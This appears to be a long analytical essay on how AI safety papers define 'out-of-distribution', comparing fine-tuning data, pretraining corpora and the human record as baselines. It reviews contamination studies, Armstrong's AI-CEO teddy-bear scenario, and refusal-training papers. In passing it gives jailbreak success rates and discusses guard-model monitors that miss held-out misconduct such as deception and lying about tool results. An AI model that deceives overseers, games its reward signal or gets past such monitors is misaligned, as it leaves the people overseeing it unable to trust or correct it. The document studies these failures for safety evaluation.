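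Test data created after a model's release can't have been in its pretraining corpus, but similar data may have been. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) showed this in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, using models pretrained to forecast series of numbers, such as weekly visits to Wikipedia pages. They tested only on data from 2026, after the release of every model in the comparison, so no model could have memorized the answers. The pretrained models still had their largest advantage on Wikipedia traffic, where the best one had 28% less error than the best classical method. Wikipedia traffic also made up most of the pretraining data for one family of models, TimesFM. On Wikipedia traffic, TimesFM beat a rival family by about half a place in the average ranking, compared with less than a tenth of a place elsewhere.

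These models don't process language, and the link to familiarity is a correlation because the researchers didn't vary the pretraining data. But the same reasoning applies to language models. The pharmacy test was written this morning, so no model released earlier could have trained on it, but the pretraining data could include much older stories about covering up faulty products.

### Searching open corpora

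When a model's corpus is open and indexed, exact counts are better evidence than cutoff dates. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve text in OLMo-2's corpus stops on November 2, 2022, a year before the cutoff on the model's information page. A researcher who relied on the stated date would have wrongly assumed that the corpus included that year's documents.

When a model's training data isn't public, researchers sometimes search a similar open corpus instead. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) does this for GPT-2, using a public imitation of its training data, and acknowledges that the real data may differ. Text found in the imitation is probably in the original too, especially if it is a common kind of text. Not finding it is much weaker evidence that the original lacks it, because the original may contain sources that the imitation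 doesn't.

An open corpus can at least support a claim about a type of scenario. Researchers could search Olmo 3's data for stories about concealed recalls, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them, but they would still miss some. In the search for semantic duplicates, the language model judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which a person had labeled one task as a subset of the other.

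### Models trained from scratch

Researchers can also establish absence by choosing the corpus first. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, so the surface form of text with typos should be new to the model. This shift is assumed, but it is plausible because GPT-4 rarely misspells words. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo could not also change how the text was divided into tokens.

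To see how the model processed typos, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that describes each vector x of the model's internal activity using a small selection from a large stock of "features", here 4,096. It computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and then reconstructs x as Dz. Training minimizes ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero.

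The team took 50 stories from outside the training set, added one typo to each of a growing share of the words, and counted how many different features became active. The count rose almost linearly. With a typo in every word, the sixth of the model's eight layers had nearly 30% more active features than it had on clean text. The researchers interpret the additional features as spurious concepts triggered by unfamiliar input.

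The experiment therefore measured how internal activity changed when one surface property of the input was probably absent from training. It did not test safe behavior, which a small model trained on simple stories hardly has. Additional features also do not prove that an input was absent from pretraining. Suresh and colleagues saw the same rise in Llama 3.1 8B, whose web-scale training data almost certainly contains huge numbers of typos. Typos in 5% of the words in MMLU questions lowered that model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. For Llama, the additional features may reflect the rarity or difficulty of the input.

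Restricting the training data of larger models can exclude whole concepts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which should contain no computer code. Given a few example programs in its prompt and 100 attempts at each problem, the model solved some simple Python exercises. In one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This exercise was only partly new to the model, because its corpus lacked Python but certainly included arithmetic and probably included secret codes.

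Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but they also report that their filter missed some later text, from which the model learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Its chat training also relied on recent Claude models, one of which scored its answers. A safety test on the finished chat model would therefore be contaminated even if the books and newspapers never mentioned the subject.

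### Presence, frequency and learning

Saying that a model "has seen" a scenario in pretraining can mean three things. It can mean that the scenario is present, so the corpus contains at least one match at the stated level. It can mean that the scenario is frequent, so matches make up a substantial share of the corpus. Or it can mean that the scenario is well learned, so the model can use it, which researchers have to find out by testing.

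A text can be in the corpus but outnumbered by older versions of it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and checked which versions various models predicted best. The RedPajama model's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted versions from around 2019. The researchers traced such gaps to old pages in newer web crawls and to near-identical copies that deduplication missed.

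Word frequency can also matter when no text matches. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares how often each word occurs in a corpus and in a benchmark. On every benchmark tested, accuracy was higher when the two sets of frequencies were closer. The comparison ignores word order, so it can't show whether the corpus contains a particular benchmark question.

A model also doesn't necessarily learn what its corpus contains. Olmo 3's training data contains a semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem, yet the 7-billion-parameter model solved only 46% of the problems in one half of the set before further training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports a similar gap for recent events. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cutoff for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's reliable knowledge ends around September 2023. The corpus probably included some later data, but too little for the model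 to learn much from it.

A safety claim can go wrong in either direction if it equates a scenario's presence in the corpus with the model having learned from it. A single account of a rare disaster puts that type of scenario inside the support of the corpus but may have no lasting effect on the model, so proof of presence would not show that the model had learned how to behave. A scenario that no one has written down may still be easy for a model if it combines familiar parts, as with talkie's decoder, so proof of absence would not show that the model had learned nothing relevant.

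### Which shift a drop in score reflects

Pretraining also makes a poor result harder to interpret. When a fine-tuned model does worse on a new test, researchers usually attribute the drop to the difference between the test and the fine-tuning data. Yu and colleagues argue that this may be a mistake for a pretrained model, because its parameters depend on both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. The drop may instead come from the difference between the test and the two datasets combined.

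The survey cites image experiments in support. In linear probing, researchers freeze a pretrained network and train only a simple final layer on top. On a number of out-of-distribution tasks, this did better than fine-tuning the whole network and beat some algorithms designed to generalize across domains. Because linear probing leaves nearly all the pretrained parameters unchanged, little of its success can come from what the network learned in fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues conclude that the higher scores came mainly from making better use of pretraining.

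The argument helps explain why the English safety training in Krasnodębska and colleagues' study carried over so much better to German than to Slovenian. Neither language was in the fine-tuning data, but German is much more common on the web, so the combined data probably covers it far better. Meta has not released the Llama models' pretraining corpus, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that a model can appear robust on a benchmark because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but still fail when the goals or the form of interaction change.

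One remedy in the survey is to make test data that cannot yet be in any corpus. The image benchmark ObjectNet uses new photographs of everyday objects, taken from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Models pretrained on the older ImageNet collection did far worse on them. Yu and colleagues warn that this protection is temporary, because developers may collect these or similar photographs for later pretraining.

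## Outside the whole of recorded human experience

The third baseline is everything people have recorded by a given date. Fiction counts, so a situation that a novelist imagined is included even if it never happened. The nearest idea in the literature is the "human training distribution" described by Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his essay *Beyond the human training distribution*, he uses the phrase to mean the real and imagined situations over which people have firm or vague preferences.

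### Armstrong's teddy bears

Armstrong imagines a company that trains an AI chief executive to raise its share price. The training data consists of good and bad decisions by executives, each paired with the rise or fall in the share price that followed. He assumes the AI has avoided the well-known failures of such training, such as hacking the stock ticker.

Instead, the AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting and has planned everything that follows. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. But the shareholders now own the only such bears. The bears bring them prestige, listen to them supportively, and manage their social media accounts so well that the shareholders become more popular.

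Armstrong designed the story to lie outside both the AI's training data and anything its designers had thought much about, and to be neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous. He himself needs more time and information to judge it. He is uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but notes that the bears are not human and that people already keep pets. He could decide either way, depending on the circumstances. He expects a superintelligent AI to face choices far stranger than this one, which is why the third baseline matters in disputes about superintelligence.

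The story contains one surprise that isn't moral and one that is. The first is that the AI, which learned from share prices, chose a plan that sent the price to zero and gave the shareholders something else of value. People can assess that by comparing what the bears are worth to their owners with the lost share value. The moral surprise is the making of the bears, which is harder to assess. Most people have never considered it, so they would have to reason from analogies, such as pets, the use of human tissue, or masters and servants. Armstrong thinks a lot may depend on which analogy they reach first and how they heard about the bears.

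### Preferences and records

Armstrong's distribution concerns what people have preferences about, while the third baseline concerns what they have recorded, so a situation can be inside one and outside the other.

Suppose a mountain village has a rule about who gets water first in a drought. The villagers teach it to their children, but nobody has written it down. A question about the rule is outside recorded human experience, yet any adult in the village can answer it.

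The bears are the opposite case. Armstrong's essay added them to the written record, but it did not settle what people think of them. They are still outside the human training distribution, or at best on its edge.

People are starting to form preferences about something similar. Scientists already use stem cells to grow brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional structures of human brain cells. *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research* (Sawai, Koike and Kataoka, 2026) reports a December 2022 survey of 326 people. Between 94% and 97% supported each of four research purposes, such as developing drugs, but 75% were concerned that organoids might be conscious and 84% about commercialization. The respondents had just read a short introduction to the subject, so many were probably forming their views as they answered. We also can't infer a preference about the bears from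 their answers, because someone can support organoids for drug research and worry about commercialization without having any view on selling a companion made from them.

### The missing answer key

Safety-transfer claims usually assume covariate shift, in which the right answers stay fixed, so a test can be scored against them. But those answers can become outdated when the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation*, a 2023 primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, including Armstrong, gives the example of death. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping. An AI police officer with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The definition had worked because a stopped heart always came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Once medicine separated these features, people had to choose which one mattered, and they generally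 chose the brain.

Machine learning researchers call a change in the right answers concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes it as the hardest kind of shift, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes. It suggests further training, possibly on new labeled examples. This works in the case of death, because people eventually agreed on new labels.

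Nobody has labels for the bears. Covariate shift requires the input x to determine how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose 100 people read about the bears just after an article on pets, and 70 approve of making them. Another 100 read the same story after an article on the sale of human tissue, and 30 approve. The approval rate depends on the article as well as on x, and x does not determine which article people ought to have read. A researcher who used the first group's majority view as the answer key would be testing whether a model agrees with people who have just read about pets.

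A moral realist might reply that the question has a right answer that nobody has found yet. Even if that is true, researchers would have no known answer to grade against.

Ordinary disagreement is easier to handle. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) accepts that real dilemmas rarely have a single correct answer, so it compares the spread of models' judgments with the spread of people's. The two matched closely where people largely agreed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examines the allocation of scarce resources, including indecision, and shows that models can seem aligned in clear cases but diverge sharply from people in contested ones. Both methods need a stable set of human judgments for comparison. A survey about the bears could produce judgments, but they might change if the questions were worded differently.

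Researchers can also grade the reasoning instead of the conclusion. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. A typical criterion gives credit for identifying a relevant consideration or weighing it against another, and some subtract points. To check that the criteria did not favor one side, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two groups' arguments had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant.

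This removes the need for an agreed conclusion, but the experts still have to know which considerations matter. They can do that for the dilemmas in *MoReBench*, many of which come from existing collections, the ethics literature and student-style debate cases. In an unprecedented situation, the decisive consideration may be one that none of them has thought of.

Writing new questions does not solve the problem either. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes a roadmap for testing moral competence that the philosopher Joshua May published in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They want questions that models have not seen, because models have in effect memorized the standard ones along with the experts' commentary. But they also say that morality varies across cultures and domains, and the article notes that a clever test cannot solve this. Mathematics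 is easier in this respect, because a computer can check a proof unlike any on record.

Evaluators can mark some answers wrong even without a full answer key. Armstrong points out that people's judgments about new situations may depend on chance but are rarely stupid. Hardly anyone concludes, for example, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he also sees a relatively straight line from the American founders' statement that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the founders did not intend.

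Almost anyone would fail a model that hid evidence of the bears' suffering from the public, but hiding evidence of suffering is a familiar wrong, even if the setting is new. Researchers can grade only the parts of the test that resemble familiar cases, so a good score on those parts is little evidence of how the model handles what is actually new.

### Resemblance to older cases

Someone might object that nothing is ever outside the record, because every new case resembles some old one under some description. A government banned the bears, as governments have banned many other products. The bears are also talking toys, as was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used an OpenAI model to hold conversations. The Independent reported that its maker withdrew it in 2025 after researchers found it sexually explicit. Even the use of human brain tissue has a precedent. *Biocomputing* describes FinalSpark,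 a company that by 2023 was giving outside researchers remote access to brain organoids, which they can stimulate and monitor with Python code.

Resemblance is easy to find. Armstrong makes a similar point on AXRP with images that show one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could tell the images apart by any single curve of either digit, so there are hundreds of features. Which of them are worth considering depends on what else the classifier is shown, and Armstrong calls the choice of two a human judgment.

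It is just as easy to make a situation new by adding details. Nobody has recorded a left-handed dentist buying a semi-sentient bear on a wet Tuesday, but the buyer's handedness and job, the weather and the day don't matter. Anyone who claims that a situation is outside the record therefore has to say which description makes it new, and that description should include the features that affect the right answer.

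Researchers can look for those features by changing one at a time. The *Nature* roadmap proposes tests of this kind, with some changes that matter morally and others that don't. As UAB Reporter explains, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

The roadmap also includes the case of a man who donates sperm to help his son have a child. According to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the case superficially resembles incest but has different ethical implications, and is unlikely to appear in training data. If a model classified the case only as "reproduction within a family", the case would match many precedents, but they would be misleading.

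Researchers should name the relevant description in their paper but keep it out of the test question. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) investigates whether standard tests inflate models' scores by pointing out the morally relevant features in advance. Its new scenarios mix those features with irrelevant details, so the model has to find them.

The relevant description of the bears is probably something like "a possibly sentient being, made partly of human brain tissue, that people own as a companion". Kumma is a poor precedent because it contained no living tissue. Brain organoids are closer, and experts have already written a good deal about them. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, warn that existing ethical guidelines may not suit new hybrids of brain tissue and computers. But they also object to treating organoids as totally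 novel, because the techniques overlap heavily with ordinary cell culture. They dislike the nickname "mini-brains" because it encourages people to assume properties that organoids don't have. Current organoids mature no further than parts of an early prenatal brain.

When a question is unsettled, people may also disagree about which description is relevant. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* compares organoids with the developing human brain, among other things, and argues that it is premature to dismiss the idea that they could become conscious. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* compares them with brain tissue surgically removed from people and animals, which can be much larger and more mature than an organoid, yet is generally regarded as neither conscious nor deserving of moral status. Whichever comparison someone accepts will largely determine what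 they conclude about organoids.

Naming the description lets critics see what a claim of novelty depends on, but it doesn't make the claim neutral. Even simple cases can be disputed. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Herd notes that people might wonder whether his six-tined fork is really a fork.

### Why the baselines are not nested

The following cases show that the safety fine-tuning data, the pretraining corpus and the human record are not nested sets. A situation can be outside the human record without being absent from pretraining, or absent from pretraining without being held out of the safety data. For the first baseline, the relevant feature is language in the German case and the particular situation in the others. The second and third columns always concern the particular situation, not its general type.

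| What the test is about | Held out of the safety data? | Absent from the pretraining corpus? | Outside recorded human experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common burglary question in German, when the safety data is all in English | yes | no | no |
| A flood that newspapers reported after the developer stopped collecting data | yes | yes | no |
| A village's unwritten rule about water | yes | yes | yes |
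| A family quarrel described only in letters in an attic | yes | yes | no |
| An invented situation found only in machine-written midtraining documents | yes | yes | yes |
| Armstrong's bears, when the pretraining corpus includes his essay | yes | no | no |
| A new scam that the developer's staff described only in the safety data | no | yes | no |

Developers write some safety data themselves, so it can describe things that no web page mentions. The scam example is possible because the pretraining corpus doesn't contain everything in the safety data.

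The letters count as recorded because people wrote them, but like much of the record, they have not been used to train any model. They are in an attic, where a program that collects web pages can't find them. If the family scans and publishes them, later models may train on them. For those models, the answer in the second column would change to "no", and the answer in the third would stay the same.

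The midtraining case is the most awkward because it gets a "yes" in every column even though the model was trained on documents about the situation, perhaps thousands of them. All three claims of novelty can be true without covering the training that matters most, so researchers also need to check the midtraining data.

The last "yes" in that row depends on who invented the situation. If a person described it in the instructions to the model that wrote the documents, as probably happened with the trading-ship charter in Baines and colleagues' experiment, it was already in the record of what people have written. It is outside that record if a model made it up and no person wrote about it, even though the developer has it stored in a file.

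Developers can also put machine-written documents into pretraining, and then the row would read "yes, no, yes". This breaks the nesting at the other end, because the corpus would contain something that the human record does not. This has already happened at the level of exact text. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model entirely on stories by GPT-4, so people had probably never written most of the exact sentences in its corpus.

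### Relative to a model or to a date

Whether something is absent from pretraining depends on the model, so a claim of absence is incomplete without the model's name. Python code is absent from the corpus of talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, apart from anything that slipped through the filter, but it is abundant in the corpora of most other recent models. Armstrong's bears are absent from the corpus of any model whose developer finished collecting data before Armstrong published the essay. The essay may well be in the corpus of a later model trained on web text, but only a search could confirm it.

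A claim that something is outside recorded human experience must specify a date rather than a model, because the record on a given date is the same for every model. Python was not part of the record at the end of 1930 but is now, so a Python exercise is new to talkie but not to humanity.

The date has to be earlier than the test, because writing down an unprecedented situation adds it to the record. Armstrong did this with the bears, and the *Nature* roadmap would have done the same with the sperm donation case if nobody had described it before. Researchers can say at most that a situation was outside the record until they wrote the test.

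Even that is difficult to support, because nobody can search every public and private record. The best available argument is indirect, for example that the situation depends on a technology that did not exist before the stated date. This rules out earlier eyewitness accounts but not fiction, because people wrote about artificial beings long before anyone could build one.

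## Which baseline claims about refusing harmful requests use

Language researchers had a way to state the baseline before many safety papers began using the term "out-of-distribution." In their 2022 review, Hupkes and colleagues define the locus of a shift as the bodies of data between which it occurs. The table pairs their five loci with examples from safety training.

| Locus | What differs | Example |
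|---|---|---|
| Train–test | a model's only training data and its test data | a small filter learns from English requests and faces German ones |
| Fine-tuning train–test | fine-tuning data and test data | a pretrained model learns to refuse burglary questions and faces phishing requests |
| Pretraining–training | pretraining and fine-tuning data, with a test that resembles the fine-tuning data | a model pretrained on web pages learns from half of a set of harmful requests and faces the other half |
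| Pretraining–test | pretraining data and test data, usually with no fine-tuning in between | a model fresh from pretraining faces a type of request absent from its corpus |
| Multiple | pretraining data from fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning data from test data | a model learns to refuse burglary questions and faces a scam too recent for its corpus |

The scheme treats every body of data as a selection from one imaginary pool. A rule f makes the selection according to some property τ of the text, such as its language or length:

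p(x_train) = p(x | f_train(τ) = true), p(x_test) = p(x | f_test(τ) = true),

with another rule, f_pretrain, for the pretraining corpus. A safety team that holds out Slovenian is choosing f_train and f_test. It usually has no say in f_pretrain, because another company collected the corpus.

Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments in 449 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Most looked for a shift between the test data and the training or fine-tuning data. Far fewer considered pretraining, and few considered shifts in more than one place. Shifts that researchers assumed without checking had become more common over the previous five years. These were mostly between pretraining and test data, which the team attributes to corpora becoming very large and often private. The review selected papers by keyword and is now four years old, so it describes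 the habits that safety researchers inherited and may not reflect their current practice.

The team also proposed evaluation cards, small grids for authors to fill in and print in their papers. A card records why the researchers ran an experiment, what kind of generalization it tests, what type of shift it involves, how they obtained the data, and where the shift lies. If a safety paper's card had a mark under "finetune train–test" and none under "pretrain–test", readers could see the baseline without searching the methods section.

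### InstructGPT and deliberative alignment

One well-known early claim did name its baseline, which was the fine-tuning distribution. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on human preferences to make InstructGPT. They reported promising generalization to instructions outside the fine-tuning distribution. For example, the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English.

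Both kinds of instruction were rare in the fine-tuning data but not absent, so the shift was in density rather than support. Neither was new to the model, because GPT-3 was pretrained mostly on web text, which includes code and many languages. The claim was also about following instructions, which is a different skill from refusing them.

A later claim from OpenAI is less specific. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) announced a method for training its o-series reasoning models. Developers teach a model the text of written safety specifications and train it to reason about them before it answers. In its abstract, the research paper *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) reports fewer unnecessary refusals and more resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It says the method "also improves out-of-distribution generalization", but the abstract does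 not name the distribution.

The team probably means out-of-distribution relative to the safety fine-tuning data, since the paper presents a fine-tuning method. But it's harder to say what has been held out when the training includes written rules. If developers removed every example about counterfeit medicine but left a paragraph about it in the specification, the model would still have learned the rule for it. For methods like this one, a held-out category should be missing from both the specification and the prompts.

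### Four recent papers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the label to refusals, or to the filters that developers use alongside them. Earlier sections covered two of these, Kumar and colleagues' curriculum-learning study and *C-ΔΘ*, and four more follow. They aren't a systematic sample, so they can show how researchers use the label but not how common each use is.

Two of the four papers replace ordinary refusal training, in which a model learns to answer harmful requests with a short refusal. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason about safety before answering, and *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains them to answer in the character of a kind, honest person. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary safety training but adds an earlier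 stage that uses trick questions, such as whether staying up late makes your life longer. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether guard models, which are separate classifiers that flag unsafe conversations, recognize kinds of misconduct missing from their training.

| Study | Safety training data | Test labeled out-of-distribution | Main result | Baseline meant | Pretraining checked? |
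|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Qin and colleagues | 5,000 harmful requests, mixed with 30,000 helpful instructions | four sets of jailbreaks | harmful responses: 61% after refusal training, 16% after reasoning training (8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1) | safety fine-tuning data | no |
| Pang and colleagues | 240 harmful requests, plus questions about personality and values answered in character | AdvBench (520 harmful requests) | harmful responses: 5.2% after standard training, 0.6% after character training (same Llama model) | safety fine-tuning data | no |
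| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 2,500 harmful and 2,500 sensitive but harmless requests, with or without 72,000 trick questions beforehand | jailbreaks from three benchmarks | unsafe or controversial responses: 53% without the trick questions, 41% with them (average over three models) | safety fine-tuning data, described as "this stage" | no |
| Feng and colleagues | 85,164 conversations marked safe or unsafe | seven kinds of misconduct | unsafe conversations caught: 90.8% of familiar kinds, 31.3% on average across the held-out kinds (9-billion-parameter Gemma 2) | post-training data | no, but the team says the tests are not new to pretraining |

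All four teams measure novelty against data used after pretraining. They could hardly measure it against the pretraining data, because Meta, Google and Alibaba have not released that data for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in these experiments.

### The same kind of test with different labels

The teams differ on how far from the fine-tuning data a test must be to count as out-of-distribution. Wang, Qin and colleagues took their harmful training requests from one dataset and tested on plain harmful requests from two others. They called that test in-distribution and used "out-of-distribution" only for jailbreaks. AdvBench is also a list of plain harmful requests from a different dataset, but Pang and colleagues called it out-of-distribution because it has "no overlap with our training data".

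The choice of rule could have reversed a paper's main conclusion. After ordinary refusal training, Wang, Qin and colleagues' Llama model gave harmful responses to only 3.5% of the plain requests, which would count as strong out-of-distribution generalization under Pang and colleagues' rule. Under Wang, Qin and colleagues' own rule, the same model generalized badly because it gave harmful responses to 61% of the jailbreaks.

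Pang and colleagues also used harder tests than AdvBench. Their Llama model with standard training gave harmful responses to 5.2% of AdvBench, but to 37.0% and 30.1% of the prompts in two jailbreak sets that they did not label out-of-distribution. Character training reduced these rates to 0.6%, 27.0% and 13.7%. The training requests came from sets of plain questions, so the jailbreak wording was apparently new to the models too. If the training data is an island, as Herd pictures it, the two jailbreak sets were probably further from shore than AdvBench, which the team did label out-of-distribution.

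Pang and colleagues also held out whole subject areas, a more demanding test than avoiding overlap. They trained on 18 of the 36 areas in a Chinese set and seven of the 13 in an English one. After either kind of training, the models gave harmful responses at most 2.5% of the time on tests that combined new questions from the training areas with questions from the unseen ones. These tests were too easy to separate the methods, so the researchers made them harder and added a harder version of AdvBench. On the harder versions, the Llama model's average rate of harmful responses was 42.6% after standard training and 16.5% after character training.

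More safety data doesn't necessarily help on the distant tests. Wang, Qin and colleagues increased the number of harmful requests in ordinary refusal training from 800 to 5,000, and the number of helpful instructions from 2,500 to 30,000. Their Llama model's rate of harmful responses fell from 7.5% to 3.5% on plain requests but rose on three of the four jailbreak sets. Because the researchers changed both quantities together, the increase in helpful instructions may have contributed to the rise.

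### How pretraining enters the explanation

Wang, Qin and colleagues explain poor transfer with an informal version of a standard result from research on adapting models to new data:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d(p_train, p_test) + λ.

ε is the rate of harmful responses, and d measures how far apart the training and test requests lie in the model's internal representations. The last term, λ, is error that this kind of model cannot avoid. In the plots, the refusal-trained model separated plain harmful requests from helpful instructions but mixed jailbreaks in with those instructions, which suggests that d was large.

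In this formula, p_train is the safety fine-tuning data. Pretraining has no separate term, but it largely determines the representations that d depends on. A test can therefore be new relative to the fine-tuning data while d stays small, because pretraining taught the model to represent the test and fine-tuning requests similarly.

The researchers credit pretraining with most of what a model needs to resist jailbreaks. They drew many responses to each prompt and checked whether the best one was safe. With 64 responses per prompt, the refusal-trained Llama model's average rate of harmful responses to jailbreaks fell from 61% to 18%. They concluded that the model already had enough knowledge about safety and that refusal training had failed to draw it out consistently.

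The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that refused at random one time in 20 would have about a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries, without recognizing anything harmful. The improvement from reasoning training is better evidence, because that training did not include the jailbreaks. But GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote the reasoning examples, so some of the knowledge may have come from those examples rather than from Llama's pretraining.

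The starting models in Pang and colleagues' study show more directly that earlier training matters. Before the study's safety training, four models described as base models gave harmful responses to between 9.8% and 94.4% of AdvBench prompts. The model with the lowest rate had been trained to imitate a larger chat model and probably inherited some refusals from it. Another model had already been through its developer's chat and safety training and gave no harmful responses to AdvBench, so its score of zero after the new training can't be evidence that the new training generalized.

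### Claims that state their limits

Wang, Xu and colleagues call jailbreaks "out of distribution for this stage". The qualification is needed because they started from released reasoning models, whose developers may have included jailbreaks in earlier safety training. The 5,000 examples in the researchers' own safety stage contained none. The trick questions were not entirely unrelated to safety. The researchers disclose that 681 of the 72,000, just under 1%, concerned safety in some way, and that they have not repeated the experiment without those 681.

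Feng and colleagues are the most explicit about pretraining, writing that their tests are "still not out-of-distribution with respect to models' pretraining data". Existing guard models were trained on vast, often undisclosed safety datasets, so it is hard to find a kind of misconduct that is new to them. The team avoided this problem by training its own guard models on a dataset that left out known kinds of misconduct, such as lying about whether a software tool had worked.

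To check the separation, the researchers then had a language model judge, for each kind of misconduct, whether samples of training and test conversations showed the property that was supposed to make the test new. The judge usually found it in under 1% of the training conversations, and most of those matches were mistakes. This supports the claim that the tests held out whole types of behavior, which is a much stricter standard than sharing no text with the training data.

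Another part of the study shows how narrow this kind of novelty can be. The team combined the guard model with a detector that measures how unlike the training data a conversation is. The detector fits a bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to a model's internal activity on safe training conversations. It then scores a new conversation with internal activity h by its Mahalanobis distance,

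√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

which is large when the activity is unusual for the training data. Adding the detector raised the average share of held-out misconduct caught from 31.3% to 38.1%. It also made the combined system flag 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. When the team added just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's data, the share fell to 7.6%.

Gemma's web-scale pretraining data almost certainly contained some Swahili. The detector flagged Swahili as out-of-distribution because its own reference data contained none, and a handful of examples was enough to stop this.

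### Which test sets were public before the models

Outsiders don't have access to the pretraining corpora, but they can compare when the test sets and the models were released. Some of the test sets in these studies were online well before the models came out.

| Test set | Public since | Models tested, with release dates | Could the test text be in pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | July 2023 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 (mid to late 2024) | yes |
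| WildJailbreak | June 2024 | a DeepSeek-R1 model (January 2025), Qwen3 (spring 2025) | yes |
| SafeDialBench | February 2025 | the same | no for the DeepSeek model; possibly for Qwen3 |
| Strata-Sword | September 2025 | the same | no |

A "yes" here means only that the dates allow the test set to have been in the training data. Developers may have filtered it out, or the collection of web pages may never have included it.

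Wang, Xu and colleagues used the last three sets, which allows a rough check of whether exposure to the test text explains the improvement. Adding trick questions before safety training cut the rate of unsafe or controversial responses on WildJailbreak by 12% to 37%, depending on the model. On Strata-Sword, which none of the models could have seen in pretraining, the reduction was 33% to 39%, so the method helped at least as much on the newest test. This only checks for exposure to the exact text, because the harmful subjects in Strata-Sword are presumably much older than the benchmark. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

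The dates are harder to interpret for Wang, Qin and colleagues' study. Meta says Llama 3.1's pretraining data ends in December 2023. Two of the four jailbreak sets were public by August 2023, and the other two appeared in 2024. After reasoning training, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 4% and 0% of the prompts in the older sets, and to 17% and 44% of those in the newer ones.

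Exposure to the older jailbreaks in pretraining would explain that pattern. The researchers instead argue that their guidelines for reasoning did not cover the kinds of understanding that the two newer sets require. A further test supports their explanation. The same model gave harmful responses to 68% of prompts from another attack, published in October 2023, before the cutoff. When the team added a relevant guideline to the model's instructions, the rate fell to 14%. However, that attack produces new prompts each time, so pretraining could have included descriptions of it but not the test prompts themselves.

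### The case for using the fine-tuning data

It makes sense for these teams to use the safety fine-tuning data as their baseline, because they are comparing ways of fine-tuning. When two methods start from the same pretrained model, both benefit from whatever that model has already learned, including any leaked test questions, so the difference between their results reflects the fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues gave both methods the same starting models and matched the amount of training text to within 0.3%. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained with and without the trick questions, keeping the safety data and settings identical. A developer choosing a method needs this kind of comparison, and can change the fine-tuning data far more easily than the pretraining corpus.

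Feng and colleagues also argue that models learn which behavior is acceptable mostly after pretraining. The web contains many examples of flattery, deception and insecure code, but web pages don't label them as misconduct by an AI assistant. If familiarity from pretraining were enough, the guard models should have recognized these behaviors. But the 9-billion-parameter model caught none of the insecure code and under 3% of the conversations in each of two sets about deceptive use of software tools. It did much better on some other held-out behaviors, such as trying to control the user, where it caught 82.7% of the responses, so how much a model can carry over depends heavily on the behavior.

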